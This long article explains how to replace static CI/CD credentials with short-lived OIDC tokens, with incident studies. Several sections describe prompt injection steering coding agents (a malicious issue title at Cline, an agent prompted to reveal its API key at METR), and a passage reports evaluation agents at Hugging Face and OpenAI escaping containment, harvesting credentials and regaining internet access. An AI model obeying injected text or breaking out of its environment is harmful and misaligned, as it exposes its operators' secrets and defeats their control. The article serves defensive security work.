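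GitHub (2026) responded by adding permanent IDs to the subject. Repositories created after July 15, 2026 use the new format automatically, as do older ones renamed or transferred after that date. Other repositories keep the old format until an administrator opts in. GitHub Enterprise Server, the version companies host themselves, doesn't have the feature.

The change should also protect many old policies. Someone who takes over a freed name today has to create a new repository there, and a policy that contains only names won't match the IDs in that repository's tokens. Even `repo:example-org/*` wouldn't match, because the new subject has an `@` where the policy has a slash. The remaining danger probably comes from names that changed hands before the cutoff. GitHub's announcement also doesn't mention renaming a whole organization, so it's unclear whether an attacker could give an older organization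 a freed name and keep the old format.

GitHub's first version of this fix, released on April 23, 2026, had a serious flaw. It joined names and IDs with a hyphen, so the example company's new subject would have started with `repo:example-org-123456/`. Organization names can contain hyphens, so an attacker could register an organization called `example-org-123456`. With a suitably named repository in the old format, the attacker would get the same subject as the company's new one. Once the company updated its policy as GitHub instructed, that policy would let the attacker in.

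The original weakness only affected names that their owners had given up, but the hyphen put active organizations at risk too. BoostSecurity's researcher reproduced the matching names and reported the flaw the next day, and the feature disappeared from GitHub about an hour later. Another person had apparently had the same idea about 19 minutes earlier and registered `aws-2232217`. GitHub later brought the feature back with `@`, which organization and repository names can't contain. BoostSecurity knows of no evidence that anyone used the flaw in an attack.

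Numeric ID claims don't require interpreting a combined string. AWS recommends testing `repository_id`, `repository_owner_id` or `actor_id` (the ID of the account that started the run). It gives similar advice for Buildkite, another build service, where someone else can register an organization's name as soon as it is deleted. Since June 1, 2026, GitLab has blocked new projects from getting tokens if an earlier project got tokens at the same path, but AWS and GitLab still recommend checking an ID.

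Moving to the new subject format can also lock out the company's own jobs. An exact-match policy written for the old subject rejects the new one, and renaming a repository now switches it to the new format even if no one opted in. *OIDC immutable subjects*, a UK Ministry of Justice guide, tells developers to update the matching Entra credentials whenever a repository switches.

EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra*, which reproduces a Microsoft notice, gives a safe order for the move: create a second credential with the new subject, switch the repository over, test a run, and only then remove the first credential. On AWS, the company can list both subjects in the trust policy during the change. It should remove the old subject afterward, because the policy would otherwise keep trusting a name that the company may one day give up.

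### Runs that outsiders can start

A policy that ends in `:*` also accepts the `:pull_request` subject. Terrateam, which sells a tool for managing cloud resources through GitHub, warns that under a repository-wide policy, a malicious pull request could add or change a workflow and take on the role. GitHub normally gives fewer permissions to pull requests from forks, so the attack mostly works for someone who can already push a branch, including an agent with a repository token.

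A trust policy that requires an exact match on the main branch doesn't always exclude outsiders. If the company's agent starts whenever someone opens an issue, GitHub runs that workflow on the default branch, so a stranger's issue produces a token with the same subject as a run that an employee started from `main`. The policy accepts the token, and the issue's text goes straight to the agent, which gives the stranger a chance to steer an agent that can assume the role.

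There are several ways to narrow this, and they check different things:

- The company can test `actor_id` and accept only runs that its own staff started. This doesn't help if an employee starts the agent on a stranger's issue.
- It can test the type of event. Google Cloud can match any claim, including the event name. AWS doesn't list the event name among the GitHub claims it can match, but GitHub lets an administrator choose which claims make up the subject, so the event name can go there.
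- It can require a GitHub environment, which is a named deployment target that can have protection rules. AWS strongly recommends adding such rules, for example to limit which branches can deploy.

When a job uses an environment, GitHub puts the environment's name in the token's subject in place of the branch. A policy that tests only the subject therefore doesn't check the branch, so the company has to restrict branches in the environment's rules or test the separate `ref` claim, which AWS now supports.

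Terrateam suggests a condition on `job_workflow_ref`, the path of the reusable workflow file that the job uses. This is stronger than testing `workflow`, the workflow's name, because anyone who can add a workflow can give it the same name as the approved one.

### Services that accept identity tokens

Federation can replace a stored key only if the service the key gives access to accepts identity tokens or credentials that a token service can issue. AWS does, so the company can move its jobs to roles and then disable its cloud access key.

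Package registries offer a similar method called trusted publishing. BoostSecurity discusses it at PyPI, npm, RubyGems and crates.io, the main registries for Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust packages. A maintainer registers the repository that may publish a package, and the registry accepts GitHub's identity token from that repository instead of a stored publishing token. In the example, the company would set this up for its release job and revoke the old publishing token.

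The registries may differ in how well they handle reused names. PyPI checks the numeric ID of the repository's owner, so neither a recycled name nor the hyphen flaw would have bypassed that check. On the other three, maintainers type in the owner and repository names. Those registries may convert the names to IDs internally, but BoostSecurity couldn't tell from their public documentation.

The repository token needs a different replacement. If the agent edits only its own repository, the job can use the token that GitHub already issues to it, provided the workflow gives that token write permission. This token expires when the job ends, so the company gets much the same benefit without a token exchange.

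Whether an agent needs a model API key depends on how the company buys access to the model. Temporary credentials from a federated role can call nearly any AWS service, so an agent that uses a model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for hosted models, doesn't need a separate key. However, Bedrock also has its own keys, and an administrator can cap their lifetime at anywhere from 1 to 36,600 days (about 100 years). A company that moves to Bedrock to use federation should restrict or forbid those keys. A company that buys directly from a model provider should treat its API key as long-lived unless the provider documents a way to exchange identity tokens for temporary credentials.

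The test database in the example accepts only a password. The agent can use its temporary role to read that password from the secret store, which is better than keeping another copy in the pipeline's settings. But the password doesn't expire with the role, so if someone copies it during a run, it will keep working afterward. It therefore has to stay on the list of credentials that the company replaces by hand. The staging server's SSH key and the email service's key also have to stay on that list, unless the company can move those services to short-lived credentials.

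## Rotating keys by hand compared with minting new tokens

Of the credentials the example company may have to replace by hand, the cloud access key is the easiest to follow through the procedure, because AWS has a command for most of the steps. Suppose the company's jobs haven't moved to roles yet, and six jobs share a key that belongs to an AWS user called `build-agent`.

### The manual procedure and where it fails

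AWS gives five steps for rotating an access key, starting with the creation of a second one. After an incident, the team has to look for copies before that, and it helps to separate handing out the new key from switching to it. That makes seven steps:

1. Find everything that uses the old key. A search of the source code misses many places. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 28% of the internal leaks it recorded in 2025 were entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. Each place the team misses is a job that will break at step 5.
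2. Create a second key. AWS allows only two per user, as TechTarget's *Rotate AWS access keys to boost cloud security* points out. If somebody started a rotation last year and never finished it, both places are taken, and the team has to delete a key before it can begin.
3. Give the new key to all six jobs. If the intruder can still read the pipeline's settings, this step gives them the new key too.
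4. Switch each job over and check that it works. A job that runs once a month is hard to check in an afternoon, and a program that started before the change may keep the old key in memory.
5. Disable the old key. Stolen copies only stop working here, and it's easy to disable the wrong key.
6. Watch for breakage. AWS lets an administrator reactivate a disabled key, which is useful if a forgotten job fails. It also brings every stolen copy back to life.
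7. Delete the old key. Until someone does, it takes up one of the two places and anyone with the right permission can reactivate it. Temporary credentials that somebody minted with the key can outlive it, so deletion doesn't end every session.

These are the commands for steps 2, 5 and 7, with a check on the old key's last use before it is disabled:

```
aws iam create-access-key --user-name build-agent
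aws iam get-access-key-last-used --access-key-id OLD_KEY_ID
aws iam update-access-key --user-name build-agent --access-key-id OLD_KEY_ID --status Inactive
aws iam delete-access-key --user-name build-agent --access-key-id OLD_KEY_ID
```

Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v3.0.0 L1*, an automated check based on a common security benchmark, suggests waiting several days after the switch and then looking for any use of the old key before going on. That is sensible for a scheduled rotation, where the main danger is an outage, but after a theft it gives the thief several more days to use the key. The thief's calls can also make it look as if some job still needs the key.

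A team that believes someone has the key should therefore consider doing step 5 first, even though six jobs will fail until they have a new one. The team should base that decision on what the key opens, rather than follow the routine order by default.

### Cline: deleting the wrong token

Cline makes a coding agent that programmers install as an editor extension or, through npm, as a command-line program. In December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude read and sorted each new GitHub issue, with permission to run shell commands. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that anyone with a GitHub account could write an issue title that tricked Claude into running code on the build machine.

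The sorting job couldn't push code and had no publishing tokens, but it shared a build cache with the nightly release job. An attacker could flood the cache until GitHub deleted the legitimate entries, plant altered ones, and wait for the release job to load them. The attacker's code would then run in a job that held the publishing tokens. Khan (2026) adds in *Clinejection* that the nightly tokens gave the same access as the production ones, because npm and the two extension marketplaces didn't separate them.

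Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan published his findings on February 9, then removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began to rotate three publishing tokens. Two of the rotations worked. In the third, someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The team checked its work on npm's management page for the organization, which didn't list the exposed token and showed zero active tokens.

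Eight days later, somebody used the stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, the agent platform from Okta's tests, so the damage was small. Cline published a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours after the release. Rizwan gives no date for the theft, but if it happened while the vulnerable workflow was running, the stolen token worked for between 8 and 58 days.

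Cline now requires a check against the credential itself, either by testing the revocation or by matching fingerprints. The example company can test its publishing token with a harmless request that needs a login, which should succeed before the token is disabled and fail afterward. GitHub doesn't display a secret again once it is saved, so a job has to make both requests. The team should delete the stored copy only after the second request.

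Cline also stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now publishes to npm only through OIDC. Each version carries a signed statement linking it to a commit and a workflow run. Under this setup, the February 17 release would have failed, because there would have been no old token to leave active. But OIDC alone wouldn't have blocked the route through the cache, because code running inside the release job could have requested its own identity token and published a package during that run. Cline dealt with this separately by removing the AI workflows and no longer using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials.

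### Trivy: old and new keys working at the same time

Trivy is an open-source security scanner, maintained by Aqua Security, that many companies run in their build pipelines. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that in late February 2026 attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the project's GitHub Actions setup and stole a privileged token. The team disclosed the theft on March 1 and rotated its credentials, but some that the attackers could use remained valid.

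On March 19, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub Action, the packaged step that other projects add to their pipelines. A pipeline that used one of those tags ran code that collected its secrets before running the normal scan, so its owners saw the output they expected.

There are two explanations of how the attackers kept their access:

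- OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the incident's entry in a public vulnerability database, blames the timing. The team didn't revoke everything at once, and the rotation took a few days, during which an attacker with a working token could have copied the new secrets. The entry presents this as a possibility and doesn't claim that it happened.
- BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026), written while its investigation was still going on, considers it highly likely that the attackers simply used the token from February, and asks whether anyone had ever rotated it.

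Aqua Security's account fits the second explanation slightly better, since it refers to credentials that were still valid, but it doesn't rule out the first.

The timing problem is worth planning for in either case. Suppose the example team replaces the publishing token on Monday and the repository token on Wednesday. On Tuesday, a thief with the old repository token could change a script to print the new publishing token, and the team would have to replace the publishing token again.

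A replacement credential counts as exposed if an old credential that still works can reach it. The safest order is to disable all the old credentials before issuing new ones. If the outage would be too long, the team can replace credentials in the order the inventory found them, starting with those that give access to others. This doesn't work if two credentials give access to each other, in which case both have to be off at the same time.

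The example team should still disable the publishing token first, but it shouldn't add a new one to the pipeline until the old repository token has also stopped working.

Aqua Security's second attempt at containment also failed. On March 22, the attackers published two more malicious Trivy images and made some of the company's internal repositories public, so they had regained access within three days. The company then locked down every service account, token and automated action in its open-source organization, tightened permissions and began moving away from long-lived tokens. Aqua doesn't specify what will replace them, so Cline is the clearer example of a move to OIDC.

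### How long a stolen credential works

Exposure time, E, runs from when someone copies a credential until no copy works. It depends on the kind of credential and on whether the thief still has access to its source.

For a static key, the stages add up:

E = D + I + R + P

D is the time to detect the theft, I is the time to find everything that uses the key, R is the time to replace it everywhere, and P is the time for disabling it to take effect. A team that disables the key before replacing it removes I and R from its exposure, but causes an outage that lasts I + R.

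For a token that someone steals once, with lifetime L and age a at the time of the theft, the formula is:

E = min(L − a, T)

Here T is the time to detect the theft and revoke the token. If the team never notices, the token still expires after L − a.

If the intruder has a foothold, meaning continued ability to run code in the system, they can keep requesting new tokens. The last request may come just before the team throws them out, at time V after the first theft, so:

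E ≤ V + L

Suppose the example company notices a theft after 48 hours, then needs 6 hours to find the six jobs and 9 hours to give them a new key. The last row assumes that evicting the intruder also takes 48 hours.

| Case | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Static key, replaced and then disabled | 48 h + 6 h + 9 h + a few minutes | About 63 hours |
| Static key, disabled as soon as the team notices | 48 h + a few minutes | About 48 hours |
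| One-hour token, stolen after 20 minutes | min(40 min, 48 h) | 40 minutes |
| Twelve-hour token, stolen after 20 minutes | min(11 h 40 min, 48 h) | 11 hours 40 minutes |
| Foothold, with one-hour tokens | 48 h + up to 1 h | Up to 49 hours |

A short token lifetime helps most when detection is slow. If the company could reliably find and revoke a stolen token within ten minutes, it would hardly matter whether the token lasted one hour or twelve. When an intruder has a foothold, the lifetime makes little difference, and almost all of the exposure comes from the time it takes to evict them.

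A limit on renewals can help a little in that last case. The Cloud Security Alliance has published a design in which each task gets tokens that last five minutes by default and can renew them only a limited number of times. An intruder confined to one task would eventually run out of renewals, but one who can start new tasks could keep getting new tokens.

In the Trivy attack, companies that used the scanner were exposed to malicious code for about 3 to 12 hours, depending on the component, according to the advisory reproduced in Mondoo's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*. If a pipeline ran the altered GitHub Action at 18:00 UTC on March 19 with a one-hour role, its cloud credentials would have expired by about 19:00, before Aqua Security had identified the attack. A static key stolen in the same run would have worked until its owner learned of the attack and disabled it, and Aqua Security didn't publish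 its guidance for users until the next day.

### METR's stolen model key

In March 2026, an attacker stole a model API key from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine behind a Google login (METR, 2026). The web application, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the login, so anyone on the internet could reach it for several days. The attacker prompted an agent to reveal its API key, then added an SSH key to the machine to keep access.

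The attacker used the API key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of model credits. Nobody noticed, partly because the model's developer had provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill. At the time, METR also had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key, and its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages during large evaluations. In the formula for a static key, D accounted for nearly all of the exposure.

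A loss of $600,000 over 21 days averages about $1,200 an hour. If the attacker had instead copied a one-hour token 20 minutes after it was issued and lost access to the machine, the same rate of use over the remaining 40 minutes would have cost about $800. This comparison is rough because the attacker might have spent faster if they had known when the token would expire.

It also assumes a single theft, but this attacker had ongoing access. With the SSH key in place, they could probably have collected a new token every hour. Even without it, they could have asked the agent again while the application was open. In that case, one-hour tokens would have saved METR very little. The theft ended when METR found the machine, shut it down and replaced every credential on it. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, started monitoring for unusual key use and shortened the lifetime of its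 credentials.

An hour is also long enough for serious damage. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* describes an attack, which Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, in which an AI agent found a leaked application secret on GitHub and signed in with it. The agent began copying data from a store of keys five minutes after starting its search. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes an attacker who planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. A token's expiry limits how long a thief can use it, but anything they copied or created before then remains.

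### Keys that nobody replaces

The formula for a static key assumes that somebody eventually disables it, but often nobody does. Each year, GitGuardian retests secrets it found in public GitHub code and confirmed as working. Of those confirmed in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026.

Newer leaks show a similar pattern. GitGuardian's summary page for the report lists 66% of secrets from 2023 as still valid, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. Much of the replacement seems to happen within about a year of the leak, and after that the share still valid falls only slowly.

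GitGuardian sells software for finding and managing secrets, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. The figures also don't measure how quickly companies respond to an incident. GitGuardian tests only secrets it can check automatically, and some of the owners are surely hobbyists or people who have forgotten the account. Still, it is easy to test whether a key works, and each of these keys would have worked for anyone who found it. GitGuardian has also sent developers nearly 12 million warning emails through a free notification program, so at least some of the owners presumably knew their keys had leaked.

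Its explanation is that teams are afraid of breaking something. They have copied the key into build systems, container images and suppliers' settings, and can't be sure of finding every copy. Leaving the key alone is the only choice they can be sure won't cause an outage this week. The number of keys makes this worse. In data from one supply-chain attack, GitGuardian found that 44% of the compromised machines held more than ten secrets, and that 59% were build machines rather than personal computers. A team that needs half a day per key could spend more than a working week on a single build machine.

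### What happens at the next run

Once the example company has moved its six jobs to roles, each job gets new credentials through the OIDC exchange at its next run. These don't depend on the old ones, so the team no longer has to find copies of the cloud key, distribute a replacement or change the jobs, which are the steps that take most of the time. It only has to deal with the old temporary credentials, which expire by themselves.

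*Back to the Future*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that many organizations deploy short-lived agents without giving them equally short-lived credentials. A coding agent that runs for 20 minutes doesn't need a key that works for a year.

However, new credentials don't make the next run safe. If the malicious issue is still open or the poisoned cache is still there, the attacker gets another chance with the next run's token. The team should keep the agent switched off until they know what went wrong.

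Three kinds of secrets still need rotation:

- Secrets that the role could read, such as the test database's password. The Microsoft case suggests that an intruder can start emptying a secret store within minutes, so the role's short lifetime gives little reason to leave the passwords alone.
- Static keys for services that don't accept federation. For them, the company still needs the seven steps.
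- Signing keys that the intruder could have reached, which mainly concerns companies that run their own issuer.

Signing keys need more care than the others because short token lifetimes don't limit the damage from a stolen one. Someone who has the key can choose the expiry time of each forged token or make another one. For a planned replacement, the company publishes the new public key alongside the old one, starts signing with the new key, waits until the last token signed with the old one has expired, and then withdraws the old public key. After a theft, it has to withdraw the old public key immediately, so genuine tokens signed with that key also fail and the jobs have to request new ones. Services that keep a local copy of the public keys may keep accepting forged tokens until they refresh it. That delay belongs in P, because the formula for static keys also applies to a stolen signing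 key.

### Automated rotation

A company can automate the seven steps for services that don't accept identity tokens but do let a program create and disable keys. A scheduled program, often part of a secret store, creates a new key, saves it in the store, waits for the jobs to pick it up, and disables the old key. The jobs have to fetch the key from the store at the start of each run, because the program can't update a copy pasted into a settings file.

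This makes a static key behave much like a long-lived token. If the program replaces the key every N hours and leaves the old one active for g more hours, each key works for N + g hours. The exposure after a single theft is min(N + g − a, T), which is the token formula with N + g in place of L. With daily rotation and an hour of overlap, a thief using METR's key at the same rate could have spent at most about $30,000.

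Tenable's *2.12 Ensure access keys are rotated every 90 days or less* reflects a common standard, but 90 days is too long to help much against an active thief. A thief who copies the key at a random moment could use it for 45 days on average. A three-week theft like METR's would have had only about a 23% chance of being interrupted by a scheduled rotation. Ninety-day rotation is mainly useful against old copies that nobody knows about, like those in GitGuardian's retests.

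Help Net Security's article, which presents GitGuardian's point of view, argues that companies must automate rotation and revocation because attackers now work faster than a team that handles requests through a ticket queue. That is plausible for revocation, although GitGuardian has products to sell here too. Replacing keys automatically has costs that the argument mostly leaves out:

- The program that rotates the keys needs permission to create and disable them, which makes its own credential one of the most valuable in the company. If an agent could reach it, the inventory has to include every key it manages.
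- An intruder who can still read the store gets each new key as soon as it arrives, so automated rotation doesn't help against a foothold.
- A mistake in the program can break every job at once, possibly at night. The article itself says that teams need to know which applications depend on a credential before they rotate it, and that takes the same search as step 1.

Somebody also has to check the logs after a rotation. The article recommends looking for new keys, accounts and role assignments that the identity created while it was exposed. A scheduled program won't do that check unless someone builds it in.

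For the example company, rotation of the test database's password is probably worth automating, because the agent already fetches the password from the secret store at each run. The email key sits in one file on one server and almost never changes, so a written procedure with a named owner may be enough.

### What federation costs

Moving to roles also takes work, and a mistake in a trust policy that lets outsiders assume the role can be worse than an old key. A job that outlasts its credentials needs a way to renew them. Some software can't use roles, and TechTarget mentions third-party applications that require static keys even when they run on AWS.

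The company also comes to depend on its issuer. If GitHub can't issue identity tokens, new runs can't get cloud credentials, although credentials AWS has already issued keep working until they expire. This adds little risk in the example, because the jobs run on GitHub's machines and an outage there would probably stop them anyway. The added risk is greater for a company that runs builds on its own machines and uses an outside issuer only for tokens, because an outage at the issuer could stop a pipeline that otherwise works.

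A compromised issuer would be worse than an outage. Anyone who could sign tokens as GitHub could assume every role that trusts it, at every company. Customers couldn't fix this by rotating their own keys; they could only stop trusting the issuer until GitHub replaced the signing key. Static keys have the advantage of spreading that risk over many separate secrets, but each is probably easier to steal than GitHub's signing key.

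Some teams keep an emergency access key in case federation fails. It is a static key with broad permissions, so it needs everything in the manual procedure, including an owner and a regular test that it still works. The company should store it where no pipeline or agent can read it and set an alert for any use, because nobody should use it while federation works.

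## How short-lived credentials are still abused

Once the example company has moved its jobs to roles, a stolen cloud credential normally expires within an hour or so. That helps only if the thief needs more time than the credential has left and can't get another one. Some attackers don't need to take a credential out of the job, because their code is already running inside a job that is entitled to one.

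### Thefts that finish before the token expires

ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The operator sets a goal, and language-model agents plan and carry out the steps. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), its author published it on July 26, 2026, and attackers were using it within weeks. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets and then used those secrets inside the companies that owned them.

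This disclosure describes the theft that began five minutes after an agent's first search. The agent's first requests to the key store failed because they used the wrong API version. Help Net Security reports that the agent succeeded about 28 seconds later, using the same secrets and the right version. A responder alerted at the first error would have had less than half a minute to act.

The stolen secret was long-lived, so this case shows only how fast a thief can be, not how a short-lived credential fails. It is also a single observation, and Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes isn't an average across the incidents. The sources disagree about the tool. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributed this case to agentic software in general, while Help Net Security treats it as part of an ARTEX campaign.

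Other intrusions took longer. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers saw attackers get from one compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. The FBI said in a November 13 alert, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, that some ARTEX intrusions took under three hours from initial targeting to privileged access.

If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its lifetime of L minutes and needs it to work for m minutes, the chance that enough time remains is (L − m)/L, or zero if m is longer than L.

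| Time the thief needs | 15-minute token | One-hour token | Twelve-hour token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 0% | 75% | 98% |
| 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 75% |

Reducing the lifetime from twelve hours to one hinders a slow intruder a lot but barely hinders the fastest. The real odds are probably worse than those in the first row, because the agent's five minutes included the search for the secret. Malicious code that runs near the start of a job also gets almost the whole lifetime, rather than a random part of it.

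The fifteen-minute tokens in this table also have drawbacks. A job that runs for 40 minutes needs three of them, so three exchanges can fail instead of one. A machine whose clock is a few minutes wrong may reject a valid token or keep using an expired one. The fifteen-minute limit is also hard to enforce on AWS, because a role's maximum session duration can't be set below one hour and a hijacked agent can request the maximum.

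For the example company, a one-hour maximum is sensible. A shorter one makes sense for a job that finishes in a few minutes and can read something valuable. Otherwise, reducing what the role can read protects the company more, because a thief with five minutes can take only what the role can read.

### Tokens tied to a private key

A stolen token is less useful if it works only together with a private key that the thief doesn't have. Two internet standards do this for OAuth tokens. One is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession (RFC 9449), which works as follows:

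1. The client, meaning the program that wants access, creates a pair of keys. When it requests a token, it signs a short statement with the private key and attaches the public key.
2. The issuer puts a hash of the public key, a kind of fingerprint, into the token.
3. For every request to a service, the client signs a new statement containing the request's method and address, the time, and a hash of the token.
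4. The service checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token. It refuses old statements and can also refuse any that it has seen before.

The other standard uses mutual TLS (RFC 8705). On an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The issuer puts the certificate's fingerprint into the token, and the service refuses the token on any connection that uses a different certificate.

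Either method would stop someone who found a token in a log, a transcript or a public dataset from using it. They do much less against a hijacked agent, which can usually use the key as well as the token. The agent can copy both if the key is in a file. If the key is in secure hardware, the agent can't copy it but can keep getting signatures from the hardware until someone shuts the agent down. With DPoP, the agent could also sign statements for later use and send them elsewhere, unless the service supplies a fresh random value that each statement must include.

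A company can use the method only where the client, the issuer and the service all support it. GitHub's identity tokens are plain bearer tokens. AWS has its own scheme, in which the job signs each request with the secret key it received, so someone who only intercepts a request can't sign a new one. But that key arrives with the rest of the temporary credentials, and an agent that can read one part can read them all.

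The example company therefore can't use DPoP or mutual TLS to protect its AWS role. These methods are more relevant to accounts that people connect to an agent through OAuth, if the provider supports them.

### Conditions on the network

AWS can also restrict where a role's requests come from. This statement in the role's permissions refuses requests from outside one range of addresses:

```json
{
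  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "NotIpAddress": { "aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24" },
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSService": "false" }
  }
}
```

The last condition exempts requests that an AWS service makes on the role's behalf, which come from Amazon's own addresses. Without it, some legitimate operations would fail in confusing ways.

The example company can't use this rule yet because its jobs run on GitHub's standard machines. The addresses of these machines change, and other GitHub customers use the same machines, so a thief could start their own job there. The company would have to pay for machines with fixed addresses or run the jobs on its own machines.

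A network condition should have blocked some of the activity in the Hugging Face intrusion, where temporary node credentials turned up at two outside hosting providers. But the agents could also send requests from machines they controlled inside the network, and they had a VPN key that let them add an outside machine to it. A team that relies on network conditions has to protect its VPN key at least as carefully as the credentials.

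### New tokens for as long as the foothold lasts

The agents in that intrusion installed a small control program on Hugging Face's workers, the machines that processed datasets. OpenAI reports that the program checked for new commands every five seconds. Each time a worker started, the program also uploaded temporary credentials it had obtained from the machine's metadata service. The agents ran code on 41 workers in all, and on July 12 they were still harvesting credentials from workers in four cloud regions.

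The metadata service replaces these credentials before they expire. If one of the copied credentials had expired, the agents could have used the control program to fetch a new one, probably within seconds. Revoking the credentials wouldn't have helped for long either, since the program could have requested more. Responders have to remove the foothold before they revoke the credentials, or at the same time.

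To detect a foothold sooner, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also tightened its admission controls, the rules that Kubernetes applies before it starts a program.

A company that runs its own cluster can also block pods from reaching the metadata service and give each program a separate identity with fewer permissions. An attacker who controls one program can then renew only that program's credentials. These measures fail if the attacker breaks out of the pod and takes over the node, as an agent did at Hugging Face.

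Some servers will also issue a long-lived token to an intruder with only brief access. On July 9, agents got access tokens valid for one year from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package server, through an endpoint that required no login. Their later attempts to get administrator rights that way failed, but a one-year token could outlast the intrusion. The server has to limit token lifetimes, because an intruder has no reason to request a short one.

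Eviction can also be temporary. OpenAI took a compromised Artifactory server offline on July 5, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server online the next day. It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and shortly after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again. Responders had blocked the routes they knew about, but OpenAI ran similar agents on similar tasks with access to the same software, and the agents found other routes.

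The example company uses GitHub's standard build machines, which GitHub discards after each job, so a program that the agent left running would disappear. However, a changed workflow file or an altered cache entry would survive and could give the attacker a new foothold in the next run.

### An attacker inside a legitimate run

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that this took six minutes. TanStack published through OIDC, the method Cline adopted after its own incident, and the attacker didn't need to steal an npm token.

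Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, which reproduces the attack's entry in a public list of vulnerabilities, describes three weaknesses that the attacker combined. A workflow ran code from an outsider's pull request with some of the main repository's access. This let the attacker alter a build cache that the release workflow later loaded, much as in the Cline attack. The attacker's code then read an identity token from the memory of the program running the release job.

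The registry accepted the token because it was genuine. It came from the right repository, workflow and branch, so even a trust policy with no wildcards would have let it through. The tests had failed and the workflow had skipped its own publishing step (Security Boulevard, 2026), but the attacker's code published the packages before the run ended. The packages had valid signed statements of origin, which identify the run that published a package but not the code in that run that did it.

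A shorter token lifetime would have made little difference, because publishing took 6 minutes and 35 seconds and code in the job could presumably have obtained another token if one had expired. Tying the token to a key in software probably wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker could already read the memory that would hold the key.

The packages contained malware that stole credentials from the machines that installed them, so a few minutes with a short-lived token left other people with many credentials to rotate manually. traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of TanStack's own account, lists AWS, Google Cloud, Kubernetes, GitHub, npm and SSH credentials among those that users had to replace.

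Coding agents make this kind of attack easier because they often have to read text written by outsiders. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs a coding agent as a pipeline step, could expose a workflow's secrets when the agent processed untrusted content from GitHub.

### Separate jobs for untrusted input and for minting

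The best defence against an attack like the one on TanStack is to keep untrusted code and text out of any job that can get a valuable token. GitHub lets a job request identity tokens only if its settings include `id-token: write`, and this permission covers every step in the job. A test script or a downloaded package can therefore request a token as easily as the publishing step can.

*TanStack npm Supply-Chain Attack (May 2026)*, a page by one developer, hari7261, recommends denying this permission by default, granting it only to the publishing job, and not letting that job load caches or files from untrusted sources. This isn't official guidance, but it follows directly from how the attack worked.

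The example company could divide its pipeline like this:

| Job | Handles untrusted text or code | Can request identity tokens | What it can get with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Yes | Yes | The test database's password |
| Build and test | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Upload | No | Yes | Write access to the build bucket |
| Release | No | Yes | Permission to publish the package |

The agent's job reads untrusted text but needs a role to fetch the database password. By default, its tokens would have the same subject as any other job's on the same branch, so the agent could assume the role meant for uploads. The company can prevent this by giving the upload job its own GitHub environment, which changes its tokens' subject, and limiting the upload role's trust policy to that subject. The release job should have its own environment and workflow file, and the registry should require both if it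 can.

This arrangement would probably have stopped the TanStack attack as it happened. The poisoned cache would have loaded in a job that couldn't request a token, and the separate publishing job wouldn't have started because it depended on tests that failed. But an attacker who knew about the separation could write code that passes the tests and tamper with the finished package, which the publishing job would then release.

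The upload and release jobs must therefore treat the files they receive as data and never run them. Someone also needs to review what the company publishes, since separating the jobs protects the credential but doesn't make the package safe. The company can add an alert for when a new version appears in the registry without a matching completed publishing step. At TanStack, that alert would have gone off on the first malicious version.

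Separate jobs take longer to run and are harder to maintain. Each starts on a new machine, and without a shared cache the release job may have to download everything again. The extra time and maintenance are worth it for a job that publishes software to other people, but a company might reasonably skip the separation for a job whose role can only read public test data.

### A role that can create an administrator

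The Hacker News (2026) describes a breach reported in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026), in which an attacker Google calls UNC6426 turned temporary access into permanent access. The intrusion started with nx, an npm package compromised in 2025, and malicious code that stole a developer's GitHub token.

The attacker used the token to get into the company's source repositories, then exploited the trust between GitHub and AWS to obtain temporary cloud credentials. They created a new administrator role, copied files from the company's storage and destroyed data in its production systems. The breach took 72 hours.

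Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* attributes the escalation to an overly permissive role, which let the attacker deploy new infrastructure and create administrative privileges. Any single temporary credential would have expired well within the 72 hours, but the administrator role didn't depend on one and would have stayed in the account until somebody deleted it.

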